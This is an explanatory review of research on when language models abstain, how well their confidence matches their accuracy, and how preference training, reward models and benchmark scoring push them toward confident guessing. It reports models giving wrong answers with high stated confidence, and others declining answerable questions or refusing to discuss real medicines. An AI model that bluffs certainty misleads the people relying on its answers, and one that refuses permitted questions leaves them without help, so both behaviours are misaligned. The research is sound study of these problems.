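### Two ways to get abstention wrong

A model can answer when it should abstain, or abstain when it could have answered. Reducing one error often increases the other, so a test needs to measure both. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. They also asked about invented names, some made by mixing parts of real species or medicine names and others given to made-up businesses, events and products.

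| Model | Declined a Wikipedia question | Wrong when it answered | Accepted an invented species or medicine | Accepted an invented business, event or product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 40.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
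| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 94.7% | 78.0% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, but it declined 56.77% of the Wikipedia questions. For every 100 questions, it got about 32 right and 12 wrong, while GPT-4o got about 53 right and 43 wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. These models are from 2024, but the trade-off applies to newer ones too.

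Llama 3.1 405B, which accepted the fewest invented names in this test, never went through RLHF in the strict sense. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 assistants to decline questions they were likely to get wrong, but did not use reinforcement learning.

Bang and colleagues call every declined Wikipedia question a "false refusal", which is too harsh because a model can have read a page without remembering everything on it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 answered 32 more questions out of every 100 than the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, but it got only about 10 more right and about 22 more wrong. If the two models did equally well on the questions that Llama 3.1 answered, Llama 3.3 was right on only about 30% of the extra ones, compared with Llama 3.1's 63% on the questions it answered. Llama 3.1 therefore seems to have declined mostly questions it was likely to get wrong, along with some it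 would have answered correctly.

Low acceptance of invented names can also be misleading. Google's Gemma models gave no information about invented medicines, but they also declined to discuss real ones. A test has to pair each invented name with a real one of the same kind to show that a model can tell them apart.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that the models they tested rarely abstained when they shouldn't have, which seems to conflict with HalluLens. One reason may be that many of the answerable questions came with the necessary information, such as a passage or a complete mathematics problem, so the models didn't have to recall obscure facts. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. As with safety refusals, that share depends on the mix of questions, and it would be lower in ordinary use if unanswerable questions were rarer than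 in the test.

### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the assistants from which developers had made them, and found that the reasoning models were worse at recognising when a question can't be answered.

| Assistant → reasoning model | Abstains when it should | Accuracy on answerable questions |
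| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

The average loss was 24 percentage points, and it occurred even in mathematics and science, the subjects these models were trained on most. Many of the unanswerable questions there were ordinary problems that the researchers had cut down to the final question. One was how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall. s1.1's reasoning identified the ladder's length as missing, then tried five metres because such problems often use that length.

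Reasoning models thus sometimes express doubt in their intermediate steps and still give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but still answer when it cannot. Schulman hoped reinforcement learning would teach models to act on such signals, but in these cases they have not learned to do so.

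Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning models abstain less because of the reward used to train them. If every training problem has a checkable answer, a model is never rewarded for declining to answer. This is plausible, but the evidence from Tülu 3 is slight, since training with verifiable rewards lowered its average abstention by only 1 or 2 points. The two reasoning models in the table learned largely by imitating other models' reasoning, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain their lower abstention. The researchers also ended s1.1's reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer", which may have made it more likely to answer.

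Longer reasoning did not reliably improve abstention. When s1.1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern. On science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

Larger models did little better. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, without many more unjustified abstentions. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

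### Newer models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures a model's knowledge separately from how it responds when it lacks the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The error rate in HalluLens is calculated only over the questions a model tried to answer.

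When the test came out, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and declined about 12%, while Grok 4 answered about 39% wrongly and declined about 22%. At the same accuracy, Grok 4 was better at declining questions it could not answer correctly.

Accuracy has since improved a great deal. An earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 (roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). These figures imply that it got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%, so when it did not know the answer, it still guessed about 73% of the time (its hallucination rate). It made about half as many errors as GPT-5, but mainly because it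 knew more.

Other models now guess far less. On version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis lists hallucination rates of 4% for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. But a low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the earlier list, at 1%. A model that small can store relatively few facts, and it could achieve such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

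AA-Omniscience mainly tests knowledge of real facts, so a good result does not show that a model will notice when a question contains a false premise or omits a dose. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, would need to test those cases separately.

### How people react to "I am unable to answer"

People may prefer a wrong answer to none, even when they suspect it is wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with answers that appeared to come from an AI system in real time. Depending on the group, the system declined to answer zero, two or four questions. Half of the remaining answers were correct and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5 and also rated the accuracy of each answer.

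Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. In the group that saw no refusals, satisfaction averaged 3.38, which corresponds to about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so a failure to notice errors does not fully explain why they preferred false answers to refusals.

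When the system refused twice, giving a reason, such as insufficient or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Refusing also did not increase participants' trust in the system. They rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

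People who strongly dislike uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused, and they distinguished less sharply between correct and false answers. They may therefore be more easily misled by false answers.

The study probably makes refusals look worse than they would in some real situations. All the questions came from TruthfulQA and had known answers, so every refusal withheld an answer the system could have given. Participants also had nothing to lose from a false answer. Someone asking about a dog's medication might rather be asked the dog's weight than be given a confident guess.

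Even so, the ratings suggest that if a developer used satisfaction as a reward, a false answer would usually score higher than a refusal and, by the odds rule, training would make guessing more common. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that the preference data used to train assistants is already biased against hedged answers. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance may therefore need to tell raters to prefer an honest refusal to a wrong answer, and give them a way to recognise wrong answers.

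## Confidence and accuracy after RLHF

To decline questions it would probably get wrong, a model needs some indication of how likely its answers are to be right. Researchers test this by measuring calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Training can damage either one without damaging the other.

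### Measuring confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n* / *N*) · | accuracy − confidence |

Here *n* is the number of answers in the bin and *N* the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

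The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

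The table shows four models that each get 70 of 100 questions right:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 99% for right answers, 95% for wrong ones | 0.29 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model that always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The model that gives either 99% or 95% has the worst ECE, yet checking every answer below 97% would catch all its errors.

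ECE can also improve without the model's confidence becoming more informative. If a model is always almost 100% confident, its ECE is roughly its error rate, so raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers its ECE from about 0.30 to 0.20.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. In a multiple-choice test, they usually use the probability the model gives to the letter of its answer. For open questions, they can sample many answers and count how often the most common one appears, or ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability of "Yes". They can also use stated confidence, which is what the model writes, such as "I am 90% sure". Stated confidence need not match the model's token probabilities, so a model that is well calibrated on one measure may be poorly calibrated on another.

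### Early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

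They also trained the models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The largest model, trained on trivia alone, made predictions with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing stories. A model can therefore learn to predict some of its own errors without RLHF.

In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues then tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very poorly calibrated, but a simple adjustment largely corrected this on three tests. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. They used *T* = 2.5 on all three tests. With two options, this turns a confidence of 90% into about 71%, which would nearly correct the model that gets 70 of 100 answers right.

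The formula for ideal RLHF suggests why adjusting the temperature alone could be enough to reverse training's effect on the model's probabilities. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*k* · *r*). Suppose the score *r* equals *c* times the logarithm of the answer's original probability, plus a constant, with *c* positive so that answers that were already more likely score higher. Training then raises every original probability to the power 1 + *k* · *c*, and a temperature of 1 + *k* · *c* exactly reverses this. Real rewards won't follow this rule exactly, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might cause damage that temperature can't repair.

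On questions with two options, changing the temperature doesn't change how the model's answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. Any damage that a temperature change can repair on these questions is therefore to calibration, not discrimination. But a single temperature may not suit every part of an answer. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, and reports calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods on three benchmarks.

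The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, which OpenAI says "hurts calibration significantly". Post-training included SFT and rule-based rewards as well as RLHF, so the plots don't isolate the effect of RLHF. The report also describes large gains on TruthfulQA after RLHF, so accuracy can improve on one test while calibration worsens on another.

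A model's stated confidence can be more reliable than its probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared the two in five assistants in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They estimated each model's probabilities from ten sampled answers and asked it to state its confidence, either for one guess or for each of four. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

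| Model | Sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one guess helped only a little, and made both Claude models worse. Asking for four guesses helped all five models, perhaps because considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, as it does in people. GPT-4 barely changed in its ability to rank its answers, so its improvement was almost entirely in calibration. Even with four guesses, the models were badly calibrated on TruthfulQA, with ECE between 0.198 and 0.372.

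Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. Their results show that stated confidence can partly make up for this loss of calibration. However, they did not compare stated confidence before and after RLHF, so their results do not show that RLHF improved it.

### Calibration on the meaning of answers

A model can express the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in that answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

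Researchers in one study ran over 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one group of models built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was much worse. This comparison is better evidence about preference training than the GPT-4 plots because it separates the effect of DPO from that of SFT.

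Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to one of two possible answers on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining and SFT minimise this loss, so they push the model towards calibration.

A reward for correct answers has a different effect. If the model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, it is right on

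0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of its attempts. If it always gives its favourite, it is right 60% of the time. The reward is therefore highest when all 50 sampled answers agree, which would count as 100% confidence at 60% accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

A base model can adjust its probabilities correctly only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. This is easy when the question is the capital of France but hard when a problem takes many steps. As the researchers expected, base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but many individual attempts went wrong. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on easier mathematics problems and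 overconfident on harder ones, so tuning doesn't always lead to overconfidence.

### Further training on correct answers

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open assistant, using SFT, DPO or the reinforcement learning method GRPO for 1,600 steps each. The training examples came from the same sources as the tests, which covered reading, common sense, news, mathematics and trivia. For the open-ended tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

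| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT greatly improved calibration and improved discrimination. On trivia questions, for example, one group of the starting model's answers had an average confidence of 100% but an accuracy of only 45%. After SFT, the corresponding group had 46% confidence and 44% accuracy.

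GRPO and DPO had mixed effects on the reliability of confidence, although according to the abstract both made it less reliable. ECE improved with both methods, and AUROC worsened only with DPO. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which is consistent with the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. GRPO lowered the error rate there by 3.3 percentage points and ECE by 0.029, about the change one would expect if the model was almost always certain and got more answers right.

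The rewards and DPO comparisons in this experiment depended on correct answers rather than human preferences, so it does not test RLHF. The starting model had also already gone through reinforcement learning, so SFT may have been repairing damage from that training. In the DPO pairs for mathematics and trivia, the rejected answer was an empty string, which teaches a model to answer but not to tell right answers from wrong ones. SFT also trained the model to judge its own answers on the same kinds of question as the tests, so the model's calibration may be worse on unfamiliar tasks.

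Better calibration helped the model decide when to look up documents. The researchers had it answer trivia questions and look up documents only when its confidence was below a chosen threshold. The starting model looked up 25% of questions at a threshold of 10% and only 31% at a threshold of 90%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. The SFT model's lookup rate changed much more gradually with the threshold. At a threshold of 70%, it looked up 58% of questions and gained 95% as much accuracy as it would have by looking up every question.

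Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation. GRPO, which again rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy more than SFT did but left the models almost certain of nearly all their answers. On CommonsenseQA, the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.170 with GRPO and to 0.088 with SFT. As in the other study, the gain in accuracy could explain all of GRPO's improvement in ECE.

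Their experiments suggest why GRPO improved calibration so little. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each training question from the starting models. In 95% to nearly 100% of these answers, the final choice had a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. GRPO can only reinforce answers that a model produces, and these models produced almost none with moderate confidence.

When a model reasons before answering, its final choice seems to repeat the conclusion of its reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite answer. The model switched its choice at least 92% of the time and was still almost certain. The probability of the final token is therefore a poor measure of a reasoning model's confidence. Sampling the reasoning and answer together several times would capture doubts that lead the reasoning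 to different conclusions.

The SFT models learned to choose an answer directly, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first, so some of the difference in calibration between them may come from the answer format rather than the training method.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

These experiments rewarded correct answers. RLHF instead uses a reward model trained on people's choices, which can add a bias toward answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of good and bad answers and attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even if the answer was bad. When a bad answer had a high score and a good one had a low score, the reward models chose the bad answer much more often than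 before the scores were added.

How certain an answer sounds can also affect its reward. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, scored different expressions of certainty. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so the model penalised doubt but did not favour the most emphatic wording. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between a plain statement and a hedged one corresponds to a probability above 99% that the plain one is preferred. Language models still preferred emphatic expressions to hedged ones when the temperature was raised, so the adjustment that repaired token probabilities does not necessarily repair wording.

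By the odds rule, such a bias should make models state high confidence more often, and Leng and colleagues found this in two pairs of models. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the SFT versions used a wide range of scores, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly chose high ones. Human raters could strengthen the bias, since an assertive tone can keep them from noticing errors.

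Higher stated confidence did not always raise ECE, however. The paper reports that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On mathematics problems with step-by-step answers, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Both ECE figures are close to the model's error rates, so the fall again mostly reflects higher accuracy. AUROC was 0.51 before and 0.52 after, so the model's stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes even before PPO.

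### Scoring that rewards guessing

A well-calibrated model may still guess if a test doesn't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests work this way, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 60% sure scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, and guessing is still better when it is only 1% sure.

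Now suppose that each wrong answer costs 3 points. At 60% confidence, a guess is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so declining is better. In general, a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

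The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. Another gives the same 60 correct answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. On plain accuracy, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the second model scores −20 and the first still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a poor answer. They doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would change developers' incentives while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to those benchmarks and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could then adapt to each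 threshold, whereas an unstated penalty would favour whichever model happened to guess at about the right rate.

Their argument applies directly to reinforcement learning that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It applies less directly to RLHF, because a reward model could learn to score an honest "I don't know" higher than an error. In that case, benchmarks matter only if developers use them to choose checkpoints or decide what to train for. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains miscalibration, since a model that correctly states 60% confidence in an answer would still score best by guessing if it were graded only on accuracy.

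A calibrated model can still make up facts. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, it can be calibrated by giving each day a probability of 1 in 365, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text, which makes it less calibrated in the sense they use. Losing some of a base model's calibration may therefore be desirable.

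### Training with calibrated rewards

Leng and colleagues tested two ways to correct the reward model's bias. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training so that it prefers high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

*r* + 2 · (*r* − average) · (*s* − 0.5)

where *r* is the answer's score without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer that scores 1 below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

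These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

PPO-C cut expected calibration error (ECE) by almost three quarters compared with ordinary PPO, without lowering accuracy. The model's stated confidence was therefore closer to its actual accuracy on average. But AUROC hardly changed, so stated confidence was not much better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Scores on two tests of general helpfulness stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

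Neither method needs known correct answers, so both can be used with ordinary preference data. But both rely on preferences or reward scores to decide which answers deserve confidence, so if a persuasive error scores well, the model learns to be confident about it. PPO-C has a further problem. Because its adjustment is proportional to *s* − 0.5, a model would get the highest reward by stating 100% confidence whenever its expected score is even slightly above average.

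A reward based on the Brier score avoids this problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have a model reason, answer and state its confidence *q*, then use the reward

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible. If the true chance is *p*, the best statement is always *q* = *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². That is larger when *p* is larger, so the model still has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration, and that using stated confidence to weight several answers improved accuracy further.

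Yaldiz and colleagues changed how the model is trained on its final choice of answer. If the choice is right, their method raises its probability, as SFT would, and if it is wrong, the method pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all the options. They trained the rest of the response with ordinary GRPO. Across three model sizes and four sets of questions, ECE was 0.03 to 0.08 lower than with GRPO alone in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy was usually about the same, though it fell by 2.7 percentage points in one case.

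SFT was still better calibrated in 9 of the 12 comparisons. One reason may be that this method doesn't aim for exact calibration. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the training targets average 100% for the right answers and 50% for the wrong ones, which gives

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%

so even a model that learned these targets perfectly would be overconfident. With five options the figure would be 68%, much closer to the true 60%.
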